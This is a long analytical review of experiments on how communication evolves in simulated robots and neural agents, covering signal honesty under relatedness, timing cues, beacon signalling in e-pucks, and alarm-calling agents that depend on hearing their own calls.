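The same lights can evolve to be reliable if the robots have less reason to compete. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, had already used the task to compare groups of ten clones with groups of unrelated robots. They selected either the best individuals or all the robots in the best groups, and ran each of the four combinations 20 times. As a control, they also evolved populations whose lights never worked.

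Working lights improved foraging in three of the four combinations. The exception was unrelated robots selected as individuals, the condition that the 2009 experiment examined. Mitri's doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), reports gains of between 7 and 17 percent in the three combinations and a loss of 4.7 percent in the fourth.

Clones selected by group evolved two opposite codes. In 12 runs, robots lit up near food and approached blue light. In the other eight, they lit up near poison, and in seven of these they avoided blue light. Groups that marked food scored about 30 percent higher, but no population switched codes in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only when it lit up, or only how it responded to light, would mislead its partners or misread their signals. Four runs in other combinations did switch from marking poison to marking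 food. Robots on the poison in those runs lit up only about a fifth of the time, so switching disrupted a weaker code.

| Selection regime | What the robots did with their lights | How they responded to blue light |
|---|---|---|
| Clones, best groups selected | Marked food in 12 runs and poison in 8 | Approached it where it marked food, mostly avoided it where it marked poison |
| Unrelated robots, best individuals selected | Lit up mainly away from food | Weakly attracted in 17 of 20 runs |
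| Unrelated robots, lights forced to be random | Lit up equally often everywhere | Clearly attracted |

Relatedness matters because a clone that follows a light to the food carries the same genome as the robot that lit up, so the genome can benefit even if the first robot loses its place. Selecting whole groups has a similar effect on unrelated robots, since they reproduce only if their group does well.

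Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, varied relatedness in finer steps. They defined it as the chance that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. For example, a group of eight with three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third has a relatedness of 0.25. They compared five levels between 0 and 1, with 30 runs at each level, and always selected the best individuals.

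Reliability was calculated like the information index, but only from moments when a robot could see some blue light. It rose with relatedness (a correlation of 0.58), but how often robots lit up did not. Among clones, runs with more light had higher scores (0.88), while among unrelated robots they had lower scores (−0.49). The amount of signalling is therefore a poor guide to its honesty, although biologists often use it this way because it is easy to count.

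*Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* reports a similar result from an experiment with living bacteria, in which populations evolving at lower relatedness showed less activity in a gene involved in making a signal molecule. But in the bacteria, the threat to signalling comes from cheats that exploit the signals of others, whereas the unrelated robots gained by hiding what they had found.

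### Whether the lights deceived anyone

In 2007, Floreano and colleagues called the unrelated robots' behaviour deceptive because they lit up away from the food while others were still attracted to light. National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* also described the 2009 results as deception. Mitri concludes in the thesis that the robots were concealing information rather than deceiving each other. Their attraction to light made sense because the crowd at the food still produced enough light to make it a slightly better guide than chance.

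It is harder to explain why robots scored lower with the lights than without them, if the lights were still slightly helpful. Mitri compared robots by how they responded to blue light. The best average score, 0.29, came at a weak attraction of 0.09, but scores did not differ significantly over a wide range that included indifference and mild repulsion. The 2.3 percent of robots outside this range had extreme responses and an average score of only 0.01.

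Mitri attributes the 4.7 percent loss to these extreme robots, but there are so few of them that they would reduce the average by only about 2 percent. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of responding to light, since robots that respond differently may differ in other genes. A better test would blind one robot in an evolved group and leave the others unchanged. If it then scored higher, the lights had been misleading it, and if its score stayed the same, it had been ignoring them or gaining nothing from them.

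### Arrival times that reveal distant food

Movement can also create an accidental correlation when agents have a channel designed for communication. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) studied communication about things out of sight, as when honeybees dance in the hive to indicate distant flowers.

In the simulation, a sender and a receiver move around a circle with a nest and five feeding sites, one of which has food in each trial. Only the sender can detect the food, and only while the sender is at that site. Its signal reaches the receiver only when both are in the nest. Each trial lasts 100 time steps, and the pair's score is the share of the last 20 that the receiver spends at the food. The researchers evolved 40 populations of 1,000 pairs for 25,000 generations, using continuous-time recurrent neural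 networks (CTRNNs) to control the agents.

The average score was 0.472, compared with about 0.2 when the receiver's signal input was fixed at zero throughout evolution. A receiver can score about 0.2 by going to the same site in every trial. So the pairs were communicating, but not in the way the researchers had expected. The sender could vary the strength of its signal, but strength hardly differed between food sites, and the score was still 0.471 when receivers were given the same strengths in every trial.

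The signal's timing carried the information. A sender that found food near the nest returned earlier, so its signal started earlier and could last longer. Bernard and colleagues shifted the start of the signal by the average difference in its start time between trials, and scores fell in 38 of the 40 populations. When they kept the sender in the nest after it arrived, scores fell in 21 populations. The second result is weaker evidence that receivers used duration, because a signal that never stops may be an unfamiliar input, like the silence in some tests of trained agents.

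The researchers then evolved populations whose senders had to move at a constant speed in one direction, so that timing couldn't vary. These senders did use signal strength, and their pairs scored higher, at 0.510, but communication took 42 times as many generations to appear. None of the populations that relied on timing switched to signal strength, probably for the same reason that the clones rarely changed their code.

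Bernard and colleagues conclude that an accidental cue gave communication a head start. This is plausible, but requiring constant speed also made the task itself harder. A sender moving at constant speed has to remember the food's site until it reaches the nest and then convert that memory into a signal strength. A sender that can vary its movement has less to remember and convert, because its position and arrival time carry some of the information, much as position stored the first object's size in some of the size-comparing agents.

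### What turns a cue into a signal

Bernard and colleagues argue that arrival time began as a cue and became a signal. Biologists use the term ritualisation for this process, in which a behaviour with some other function evolves into a display. As evidence, Bernard and colleagues report that the start of the signal first depended on the food's site 1.4 generations, on average, before the average score first exceeded 0.2 (standard deviation 2.1 generations).

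This order was almost inevitable, because a receiver can't follow the food until something it senses varies with the food's location. The short gap also suggests that timing was only briefly a mere cue. The senders' return trip had no earlier function either. Only the receiver's feeding counted towards the score, so selection could only ever favour a sender's movements through their effect on the receiver. The first useful differences in timing probably came from random wiring.

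Stronger evidence that a cue has become a signal can come from three sources: the ancestors of the final agents, emission when no receivers are present, and new populations in which receivers cannot respond. The studies used them to different extents:

| Test | Robots with lights | Senders and receivers on a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the ancestors | Population averages in each generation, but no individual lines of descent | First appearance of informative timing and of higher scores, but no individual lines of descent |
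| Compare emission with and without receivers present | Not done | Not done |
| Evolve new populations whose receivers cannot respond | Done, with a comparison of both reliability and scores | Done, but with a comparison of scores and not of the senders' timing |

*On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* comes closer to giving a history of the agents themselves. Its agents are sets of equations, so researchers can read them to see whether a received signal affects anything. Snapshots from one evolutionary history show agents that ignored the signals they received, and later agents whose signals correlated with their position. Because the snapshots come from a single history, we can't tell from them whether this order is typical.

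Testing a finished agent alone does not settle whether its behaviour evolved as a signal. The senders on the circle had no sensor for the receiver, so they would have behaved the same way in the nest without a receiver, even if that behaviour had evolved entirely for the receiver's benefit. The foraging robots could see each other's lights, so if they emitted light differently when alone, they might only have been responding to the missing input.

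The most direct evidence comes from a 2010 experiment in which Mitri and colleagues evolved new populations of robots that could light up but were blind to blue light. Relatedness had no significant effect on these robots' scores, which suggests that it had improved foraging through communication. Among unrelated robots, light was a less reliable sign of food in populations that could see it than in blind ones. Crowding around food still linked light to food in the blind populations, but a robot could not lose its place there by lighting up. Selection for concealing food therefore depended on other robots responding to the light.

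The size of the difference is less certain than its direction. The unrelated robots that could see blue light also scored lower than the blind ones, so fewer of them may have been at the food. A smaller crowd would make the lights less reliable as a sign of food even if each robot used its light in the same way. Comparing how often individual robots lit up at the food would show how much of the difference came from concealment and how much from crowding.

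If concealment explains the difference, staying dark at the food evolved because of its effect on others, which is a requirement for a signal in the strict sense. The light that remained could still be a cue. The equivalent test for the senders on the circle would compare their arrival times in the normal populations with those in populations whose receivers always got zero.

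## Two robots with equal scores and different uses of one signal

The unrelated foraging robots avoided lighting up at food because others competed for it. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, removed that conflict by giving both robots in a pair the same genome and a shared score. Three runs ended with almost the same score, but the robots signalled when they were on food in one run, never in another, and almost all the time in the third.

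### Searching for food that only shows up underfoot

Two simulated e-pucks, which are small two-wheeled robots, search a square arena, 1 metre on each side, for 60 seconds. The food is a circle with a radius of 10 cm, which covers 3.1 percent of the floor and has room for both robots. A robot detects the food only when the sensors on its underside pass over it. Fitness is the share of time a robot spends on the food, averaged over both robots and six episodes. Signalling and approaching the partner add nothing to fitness.

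Fifteen times a second, each robot either emits a signal or stays silent. The signal is a single bit, but the receiver also senses the direction it came from and its strength, which falls with distance. The controller is a gated recurrent network with 16 units and some direct connections from inputs to outputs. Evolution set its 1,768 parameters over 150 generations in populations of 48.

Montes-Gonzalez took the best controller from the end of each run and tested it in 100 new episodes, running each episode three times. The signal worked normally the first time, never arrived the second, and arrived from a random direction the third. When the direction is random, the receiver can still detect that its partner has signalled, but not where the partner is. The honeybee's waggle dance has a similar division. According to *Combined effects of waggle dance communication and landscape heterogeneity*,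 one component of the dance alerts other bees to food, and another gives its distance and direction.

Montes-Gonzalez also measured signal specificity, which compares how often a robot emits on the food with how often it emits elsewhere.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emits when on the food | 96.3% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Emits when off the food | 1.3% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Score with normal signal | 0.588 | 0.574 | 0.600 |
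| Score with signal off | 0.460 | 0.571 | 0.103 |
| Score with random direction | 0.353 | 0.566 | 0.203 |

The differences between the three normal scores could be due to chance (p > 0.38 for each comparison). The robot pairs also spent similar shares of their time on the food together, between 44 and 49 percent. An experimenter could not tell from the scores that the runs had evolved different strategies.

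### What a correlation with food leaves out

An analyst with only a log might rank the three signals by the mutual information between emitting and being on the food. We can estimate this from the published table by treating the score as the share of time a robot spends on the food. In run 1, the robot emits in 0.588 × 0.963 + 0.412 × 0.013 = 57 percent of steps, so emission has an entropy of 0.99 bits. Knowing whether the robot is on the food reduces this to 0.18 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.81 bits. In run 3, the robot emits in 89 percent of steps, and the same calculation gives 0.49 − 0.41 = 0.08 bits. These figures are approximate because the emission rates come from 30 episodes and the scores from 100.

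By this measure, run 1's signal is ten times as informative as run 3's. But randomizing the signal's direction lowered the score by 0.397 in run 3 and by only 0.235 in run 1. The pair in run 3 therefore depended more on knowing where the signal came from, even though the signal hardly correlated with food.

The explanation is that a near-constant signal works as a beacon, which lets the receiver find its partner, and the partner is often on the food. If a robot in run 3 is on the food 60 percent of the time, and both are there together 44 to 49 percent of the time, then when one robot is off the food, the other is on it roughly 28 to 40 percent of the time, compared with a 3 percent chance that a random spot on the floor has food. Mitri and colleagues' random lights pointed to food for the same reason, since robots that had found it stayed there.

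Signal specificity can't detect this because it compares the sender's signaling with the sender's situation and ignores the direction the signal comes from. A better measure for the beacon would be the mutual information between that direction and the direction of the food, calculated when the receiver is off the food. Mitri and colleagues' information index was closer to this because it recorded where the light was in a robot's view.

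The beacon may also carry more information about food than the 0.08-bit figure suggests. Its pauses are rare, but by the same calculation, 99 percent of them come from a robot on the food. If the pauses occurred independently, ten steps on the food would contain at least one pause 85 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for ten steps elsewhere. A network with memory could use this to tell whether its partner is on the food. The random-direction test kept the pauses, so it shows that direction matters but not whether the pauses do. Filling in the pauses while keeping the directions correct would test whether the pauses matter.

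### Depending on a signal and gaining from it

The two signalling runs differed in whether silence or random directions did more harm. Run 1 lost 0.128 in silence and a further 0.107 when the signal came from random directions, so false directions were worse than no signal. In run 3, silence was worse. Montes-Gonzalez warns against reading too much into that result, because silence is an unfamiliar input for robots that have almost always received a signal. The random-direction test is better evidence here because the robots still receive signals.

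These losses don't measure how much a pair gained by evolving a signal. Run 2's robots never signalled, yet they scored only 0.014 less than run 1's and 0.026 less than run 3's. When Montes-Gonzalez switched off the signal in run 1, the score fell to 0.460, well below run 2's. Perhaps run 1's robots had less need to become good at searching alone, or perhaps that run produced weaker searchers. A fair estimate of the gain would need many runs with a normal channel and many with a channel scrambled throughout evolution. Lowe and colleagues' results suggest this comparison.

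With another of Montes-Gonzalez's controllers, the robots signalled and listened but gained nothing from it. The controller combined the evolved network with fixed reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles, and a model of the basal ganglia chose which of them controlled the wheels. The robots signalled in 97.1 percent of steps on the food and 16.4 percent of steps off it, which works out at about 0.42 bits of information about whether a robot was on the food. Switching the signal off did not lower the score (0.268, against 0.257 with it on), but randomizing the signal's direction reduced it to 0.195.

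Montes-Gonzalez reports no test of whether that drop is reliable, but if it is, the receivers were using the direction. They may have gained nothing because these robots spent so much time away from food that about a third of their signals came from somewhere else, compared with about 1 percent in run 1. The reflexes also interfered. The avoidance reflex treated a nearby partner as an obstacle, and the two robots were on the food together only 4.9 percent of the time. But the avoidance reflex preceded only 5 of 46 departures from the food, so Montes-Gonzalez thinks the reflexes did more harm by taking over during the search, in about a third of all steps.

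In three further runs, evolution could also adjust how strongly each reflex competed for control. It weakened obstacle avoidance in all three, and scores rose to between 0.356 and 0.369, still far below those of the network alone. Only one of these pairs evolved a useful signal on food, which added 3.7 seconds of feeding per robot.

### When the robots already know where the food is

A signal is redundant if the receiver can get the same information in another way. To test whether redundancy prevents communication, Montes-Gonzalez gave the network two more inputs, the direction of the food and how close it was. With these inputs, the robots drove almost straight to the food, and both reached it in every test episode. Emission in the population fell below 1.5 percent by generation 65 and to zero by generation 90. The final score was 0.928 whether the signal was normal, turned off or made to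 come from a random direction.

Montes-Gonzalez concludes that communication disappears when robots can get the same information elsewhere. This is plausible, but the evidence is a single silent run with a compass, and one of the three runs without a compass was also silent. If a third of runs end up silent regardless of the compass, a single run has a one in three chance of being silent. Three silent runs out of three would be stronger evidence, because that would happen by chance only about 4 percent of the time.

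Redundancy also explains only part of the result. It removes any advantage in signalling, but emitting signals carried no direct penalty for these robots, so selection did not directly act against it. In Cangelosi and Parisi's work, ignored signals drifted but did not stop. Emission may have ended here because stray signals distracted the partner, or because the few genomes that took over the population happened to be silent. Allowing robots to emit but not receive signals would help separate these explanations, because the signals could not distract a partner.

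An experiment with an imposed signal gives better evidence of redundancy. *Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (Montes-Gonzalez, 2026) used robots that sensed the direction of the food from the start. Fitness included a bonus for signalling at the food and a penalty for failing to, and a fixed rule made robots signal 90 percent of the time once they had arrived. Over 500 episodes, one robot reached the food in 49.8 percent with the signal on and 49.0 percent with it off. Its partner reached the food in 71.2 percent with the signal on and 73.4 percent with it off. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

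That signal could still have had a narrower use. Robots often got stuck against obstacles, and they freed themselves at 12.2 percent of decision points when receiving a signal and 1.5 percent when not. Montes-Gonzalez interprets this as help in getting unstuck. But the comparison comes from a log, and a robot received the signal only after its partner had reached the food, so the moments with and without a signal also differed in how far the episode had gone and how the robots were placed. The 2,054 decision points with a signal came from 150 episodes, and many must have belonged to the same long stall, so the reported significance is far too strong. A direct test would be to copy the simulation at the moment a robot gets stuck, then run it with and without the signal.

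### The same strategies in a larger arena

Information about food should be more valuable when food is harder to find. Montes-Gonzalez enlarged the arena to 1.5 metres on each side, reducing the food's share of the floor to 1.4 percent, and lengthened the episodes to 90 seconds. Montes-Gonzalez then tested the controllers from the small arena in the larger one without further evolution, and also evolved new controllers there from the start in three runs. By coincidence, the new runs produced the same three strategies. The table's middle column is calculated from the percentage losses that Montes-Gonzalez reports.

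| Strategy | Evolved and tested in the small arena | Evolved in the small arena, tested in the large one | Evolved and tested in the large arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal on food | 0.588 | about 0.56 | 0.551 |
| Beacon | 0.600 | about 0.46 | 0.229 |
| No signal | 0.574 | about 0.37 | 0.387 |

The signal on food did best in the large arena both times. Among the runs that evolved there, each robot with this signal spent about 15 seconds longer on the food than each robot in the pair without a signal. Switching the signal off reduced the score to 0.378, almost the same as the 0.387 of the pair without one, so here the loss from switching it off does match the apparent gain from having it.

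The percentages contradict Montes-Gonzalez's claim that both tests put the strategies in the same order, and the conclusion that a beacon can be worse than no communication in a large arena. After the move, the small-arena beacon lost 23 percent of its score and the silent pair lost 36 percent, which leaves the beacon ahead. It also scored about twice as much as the beacon that had evolved in the large arena. That beacon's low score of 0.229 therefore reflects something about its run, possibly poor searching, and does not show that beacons fail when food is hard to find.

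Whether honeybee colonies benefit from their dance also depends on their surroundings. *Dancing Bees Improve Colony Foraging Success as Long-Term Benefits Outweigh Short-Term Costs* describes a comparison of five habitats in which Donaldson-Matasci and Dornhaus found that colonies benefited from the dance's spatial information in only one. In an earlier study, Dornhaus and Chittka found a benefit in a tropical habitat but not in temperate European ones.

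Communication evolved in two of the three runs in the larger arena, the same as in the small arena. With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share in either arena runs from 9 to 99 percent, so the experiment could hardly have detected a change.

Montes-Gonzalez acknowledges that there were few runs and that the tests cover only one controller from each population. The signals have also been used only in simulation so far. The model's driving speed is within 0.1 percent of that in Webots, an established robot simulator, and its turning speed is within about 4 percent.

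### Why identical conditions give different signals

*How do communication systems emerge?*, by Scott-Phillips, Blythe and colleagues, offers a possible explanation for run 2's silence. Signals and responses are useless without each other, so a population that has neither may never acquire both. This should have been less of an obstacle for the e-pucks than for most populations, because a random network's emission output is as likely to be above the threshold as below it. Some robots in the first generation must therefore have been emitting. A partner that drove towards them would have begun to use the signal as a beacon, unless the population lost its signals before that response appeared.

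Researchers need many more runs to find out how often each strategy evolves. In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012) evolved 20 populations for 1,000 generations. Groups of 20 cloned robots searched for food that they could detect only when they were on it, and each robot could light up blue or green. In every population, robots evolved to show one colour on the food. In 11 populations, that was their only signal. In the other nine, they also showed the second colour away from the food, indicating to others where food was absent.

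Wischmann and colleagues tested whether these lights affected scores by blocking each colour, on and off the food, in every generation of every population. Blocking the colour shown on food lowered scores in both groups. Blocking the second colour off the food never had a significant effect in the one-signal populations, but it lowered scores in the two-signal populations in every generation after the first.

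The two strategies therefore diverged almost immediately. Wischmann and colleagues attribute this to chance differences in which mutations and recombinations came first and how they spread. But each population also began with its own random genomes, so a difference that matters by the second generation may have been present in the first. Starting several populations from the same genomes and varying only the later mutations would separate the two sources of chance.

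The populations did not converge later, even though the one-signal strategy scored higher (0.196 versus 0.168). As with Floreano and colleagues' clones, changing only one half of a working code would probably have broken it. Bernard and colleagues found a less obvious split among their 40 populations. Twenty relied on both the start and the duration of the signal, and 18 relied on the start alone. Nunley's 112 perfect-scoring agents also solved a single task in several ways.

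A population's score among its own members may not predict its score when mixed with another population. Wischmann and colleagues put ten robots from one population in the arena with ten from another, for every pair of populations. The one-signal robots' scores fell by 43.6 percent on average, to 0.111, while those of the two-signal robots fell by only 16.1 percent, to 0.14. The two-signal strategy, which had been less efficient, now scored higher, although no population had evolved against competitors.

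Pairing agents from different runs also tests whether they share a code. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) reports this test on agents that were trained rather than evolved. Their messages carried information about both the goal's location and the direction to steer, and each of 25 separately trained codes worked well with its own receiver. Across all 600 pairings of a code with a receiver from another training run, the receivers read the messages no better than chance, even after the researchers relabelled the symbols to match as closely as possible. The e-pucks have only one symbol, so an experimenter could pair a robot from run 1 with one from run 3 without any relabelling. If the first robot treats any signal as a sign of food, the second should keep drawing it to empty floor.

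## Alarm-calling agents that depend on hearing themselves

The listening tests described so far checked whether another agent responded. Nunley asked whether a call can also affect the agent that makes it. In the predator task, only one agent in each pair is warned which type of cover will be safe, and both agents hear their own calls as well as their partner's. Of the 112 agents with perfect scores, about a fifth called during the threat and depended on hearing themselves.

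### One channel for both callers

The agents move over a square area whose opposite edges join and which is divided into a grid of 16 cells. Each cell has one of two cover types, chosen at random. The predator strikes every 150 time steps, five times per trial, and eliminates any agent on the wrong cover type. An agent can't see its partner or tell which direction a call came from.

Both agents' calls, each 0 or 1, add up on a single input, so an input of 1 could come from either agent. Each agent hears its own call at full strength, one step after making it.

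Several earlier minimal models of evolved communication included self-hearing, although Nunley describes it as absent from them. Marocco and Nolfi, in *Self-Organization of Communication in Evolving Robots*, gave each robot an input for its own last signal. Tuci, Ampatzis and colleagues (2006), in *Operational Aspects of the Evolved Signalling Behaviour*, evolved groups of three robots that heard all their sounds added together, and more than 92 percent of the sound reaching each robot was its own. Di Paolo, in *Behavioural coordination structural congruence and entrainment*, studied pairs that had to find each other by sound, and showed by perturbing them that an agent's signalling helped control its own movement. Nunley adds a count, across more than a hundred separately evolved agents, of how often this happens.

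### Profiling each agent alone

Nunley first tested every agent without a partner. The inputs stayed fixed for 100 steps in one of three conditions: a warning while the agent was on safe cover, a warning while it was on unsafe cover, or no warning. Nunley averaged two versions of each condition, one for each cover type. A warned agent should keep moving on unsafe cover and stay put on safe cover, so the difference in movement between the two warning conditions shows whether it escapes properly.

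Nunley then repeated the test with the agents unable to hear their own calls. An agent counted as dependent if this changed its total calling by more than 1.0 or left a movement difference of less than 1.0. An agent could therefore count as dependent if its calls changed but its movement did not.

A test with fixed inputs can miss a call that an agent makes only when its inputs change. In a further test, Nunley kept an agent on one type of cover for 50 steps, switched the cover input, and recorded another 50 steps. One version switched from safe to unsafe cover, and the other from unsafe to safe.

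Three strategies accounted for 91 of the 112 agents. Safety callers call once they are on safe cover and don't depend on hearing themselves. Alarm indicators don't depend on it either, but they call whenever there is a threat, wherever they are. Self-regulatory callers also call throughout the threat, but they do depend on hearing themselves. Of the other 21 agents, five called from safety and depended on hearing themselves, four called only on unsafe cover, and 12 showed no difference in calling between the conditions.

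Agents that called during the threat were much more likely to depend on hearing themselves (22 of 47) than agents that called from safety (5 of 49).

### Removing channels in the full task

Nunley next put each agent back in the full task with a partner and removed self-hearing, the partner's calls, or both. With all calls intact, every agent scored 1.0.

| Strategy | Agents | No self-hearing | No calls from partner | Neither |
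|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety callers | 44 (39%) | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Alarm indicators | 25 (22%) | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| Self-regulatory callers | 22 (20%) | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.23 |

Nunley classified the agents in one setting and tested them in another, which is stronger than doing either alone. If he had sorted agents by how much they lost in the full task, the groups would have differed in that loss by construction. The profile alone might have revealed responses that never matter for survival, because an agent in the task rarely meets the same inputs for 100 steps. The full task alone can't show why a score fell, because removing an agent's own call also lowers the sum on its call input, so it may misread its partner. An agent tested alone has no partner to misread, so if it stops escaping properly, the cause must be the loss of its own call.

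The two stages are not completely independent, because the label "dependent" was already based on removing self-hearing. The gap between 0.73 and 0.40 mainly shows that the result carries over from one setting to the other. Grouping the agents only by when they call avoids this problem. Without self-hearing, the 47 agents that call during the threat average 0.58, and the 44 that call from safety average 0.90. Even if the five dependent agents that call from safety had all scored zero, the average for that group would still be 0.81.

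It is less clear which agent's survival suffers, because the score combines both agents and both lost self-hearing at once. A warned agent whose calls falter when it can't hear itself might still escape but give its partner the wrong information. Removing self-hearing only from the warned agent and scoring the two separately would show how much of the loss comes from the warned agent's own failure to escape.

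Scores were equal, at 0.58, without the partner's calls. Nunley takes this as evidence that the effect of self-hearing is specific and doesn't reflect some agents' greater reliance on communication in general. But 0.58 is surprisingly low. If every strike counted separately, a pair would score 0.75 if the warned member always survived and the other guessed. Either an agent that dies early is also counted as failing the later strikes, or the missing calls disrupt the warned agent's behavior too, perhaps because their absence is an unfamiliar input.

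### Calling after acting and calling in order to act

Alarm indicators and self-regulatory callers are easy to confuse. In the profile, both call under threat whether or not they are safe, and in the full task their performance drops equally when they can't hear their partners. An analyst who measured only what the calls correlate with and how much receivers rely on them would put all 47 agents in one group. Playing the calls to other agents, as researchers did with vervets, would not separate the two types either, because they differ in how the call affects the caller.

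Nunley explains the strategies by the order of cause and effect. Safety callers act and then call, while self-regulatory callers call in order to act. The order of events in a log could not have established this, because alarm indicators and self-regulatory callers both start calling before they reach safety, even though the call plays a different role in each group. Transfer entropy from call to movement might also be positive in both groups, since the hidden units that drive the call also drive the movement.

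The order of events is more informative for safety callers. A call that starts after an agent has reached cover can't have brought it there, but it could still help the agent survive by keeping it there until the predator strikes.

The evidence for the order itself is also patchy. Of the 49 agents that call from safety, only 15 started calling when the cover input switched from unsafe to safe and did not respond to the opposite switch. No pattern was more common, so at most another 15 can have responded to both switches, and at least 19 did not respond to reaching safety. Their networks may have stayed in the state that the first 50 steps left them in, or the remaining 50 steps may have been too few for a response.

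Of the 47 agents that call during the threat, 26 responded to the switch in both directions. Nunley considers this consistent with a general response to threat. But the warning stayed the same during these tests and only the cover changed, so many of the calls must have depended on the caller's own situation, at least briefly.

### Codes that the profile averages away

The 12 agents without a steady difference in calling still survived less often when Nunley removed communication. Four of them responded to a switch in cover, two only when they reached safety and two in both directions. The other eight responded in neither test. An analyst who had only the profile would conclude that these eight do not communicate.

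The calls almost certainly carry information about which of the two cover types is safe. The unwarned agent needs 1 bit of information to choose between them, and the calls are its only source. A perfect score over 20 trials means that it chose correctly at all 100 strikes, which it would almost never do by guessing.

One likely reason for the false negatives is that Nunley averaged over cover types. Suppose an agent calls whenever it is on cover type A:

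| Cover underfoot | Safe cover | Condition in the profile | Does it call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Safe | Yes |
| B | B | Safe | No |
| A | B | Unsafe | Yes |
| B | A | Unsafe | No |
| A | No warning | No predator | Yes |
| B | No warning | No predator | No |

The agent calls in half the cases in every condition, so its average calling rate never changes. But once a warned agent with this code has settled on safe cover, it calls if that cover is A and stays silent if it is B. Switching the cover from B to A would start the call and switching it from A to B would stop it, so averaging over cover types could hide this response too.

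The same argument applies to the three main strategies. A call that meant only "there is a threat" or "I am safe" would be equally common for both types of safe cover, and the partner would still have to guess which type was safe. So the alarm indicators and safety callers must also vary whether they call, when they start or how they space their calls, depending on which cover is safe. For example, an alarm indicator that called only when the warning was for type A would appear in the averaged profile to call at a moderate rate whenever there was a threat. Nunley's labels describe when the agents call on average, but not how their calls tell the partner which cover is safe.

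The profile also can't detect calls that an agent makes only in reply to a partner, because no partner was present. The warned conditions don't show how an unwarned agent behaves when it hears a call. Reporting all six combinations of inputs separately, and repeating them with the partner's call on and off, would cover most of these cases.

### What an agent gets from its own call

Nunley suggests that self-hearing may work as an external memory for a network too small to store much internally. Mirolli and Parisi describe a clear evolved case of this in *How can we explain the emergence of a language*. An agent starts at one end of a corridor of 11 cells, with an edible or poisonous mushroom at the other end. Another agent near the mushroom signals once which kind it is, then leaves. The first agent's network has no feedback connections, so it can keep the message only by repeating it to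 itself at every step.

The populations managed this, with average fitness ranging from 0.78 to 0.95. An agent without signals can reach at most 0.55. They also did better than populations in which agents could not hear themselves but the other agent kept signalling throughout, where fitness ranged from 0.5 to 0.8. Mirolli and Parisi explain that an agent that has to understand its own signals benefits from making them clear, so signals stayed more reliable even though the other agent gained nothing from being informative.

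Memory is a less convincing explanation of the self-regulatory callers' behaviour in the profile. The warning and the cover were both present throughout the 100 steps, so the agents had nothing to remember, yet their responses to safe and unsafe cover differed less when they could not hear themselves. An agent has to compare the warning with the cover to tell whether the cover is safe, because neither input is enough alone. This comparison is an exclusive-or, which is difficult for a small network. The call may help because the simulator rounds it to 0 or 1 before feeding it back, which in effect gives the five-unit network a sixth unit that switches sharply. Networks with more hidden units might not need this help, but Nunley has not yet tested them.

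Losing self-hearing also disturbs some agents more than others. A safety caller is mostly silent while it escapes, so the experimenter has little to remove until it reaches cover. A self-regulatory caller calls the whole time, so removing its calls exposes it to a silence it never experienced under threat during evolution. This difference partly explains the gap between 0.90 and 0.40. Alarm indicators, which scored 0.73, are a fairer comparison because they also call during the escape.

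Replacing an agent's own call with a matched but irrelevant one would help to separate these effects, but Nunley did not do this. The experimenter could feed the agent its own calls from an episode in which the other cover type was safe, and leave the partner's calls unchanged. If the agent escaped as well as before, it would need only the familiar level of input. If it headed for the wrong cover, the content of its own call would be guiding it. The experimenter could also substitute a constant tone. An agent that escaped equally well with the tone would be using its call as a steady push rather than as information about its situation.

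Marocco and Nolfi ran a test like this on signals between robots. Four robots had to divide themselves equally between two target areas. Two robots in the same area produced a fluctuating signal, which kept others out and made a third robot leave. When Marocco and Nolfi replaced it with steady signals at ten different strengths, the robots did worse with all ten. Robots left an area that held only two when the signal was weak, and extra robots came in when it was strong. The fluctuation mattered, but the test doesn't show whether its effect came from robots hearing each other or from each robot hearing itself.

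Tuci and colleagues kept the sound close to its normal level by changing only its apparent source. They calculated what a robot would hear if the others faced another way, and the group failed more often as the angle increased. This disrupts a robot's input less than silencing the sound would, but it altered only the sound from other robots. An equivalent test in Nunley's agents would delay the agent's own call by a few steps, which would also show whether self-regulation still works with a more realistic delay.

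### Which agents the percentages describe

Thresholds of 1.0 separate the strategies. Nunley reports that the main order of the strategies persists when these thresholds change, but also that dependence varies continuously. The division into 25 alarm indicators and 22 self-regulatory callers therefore partly reflects where the thresholds are set. Even with fixed thresholds, a sample of 112 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 28 percent for the share of self-regulatory callers.

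That share applies only to perfect scorers, which came from about 5 percent of the runs. Most agents from the other runs also survived at high rates, but nobody has profiled them. Self-regulation might be common across all the runs but slightly unreliable, or it might be rare but unusually likely to produce perfect scores. Profiling a random sample of all the runs would distinguish these possibilities.

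Self-hearing was also available in every run, so the results don't show that it helped evolution find a solution. Marocco and Nolfi tested this for signals between robots by also evolving teams that could never detect them. Teams that evolved with signals and then lost them did about as well, which suggests that they had kept a good strategy for acting alone. Nunley's self-regulatory callers may have no such fallback, but only runs without self-hearing could show how well agents of this size do when they evolve without it.

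All the pairs were clones. This matters because a partner's call adds as much to an agent's single call input as the agent's own call does, so it might also help sustain the agent's escape. In the self-regulatory pair that Nunley illustrates, both agents call throughout the threat and seem to keep each other going. A partner with a different code might interrupt that loop. *The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents* (Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo, 2023) tested evolved agents with partners whose networks differed from their own. A similar test here could pair a self-regulatory caller with a safety caller.

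Nunley proposes that self-regulation could help explain why some animals give alarm calls when few or no others are there to hear them. If so, loud noise should disrupt escape more in animals that call while fleeing than in those that call from a safe position, as meerkat sentinels may do. The agents are a loose model of such animals, because many animals' brains dampen their response to their own voice.

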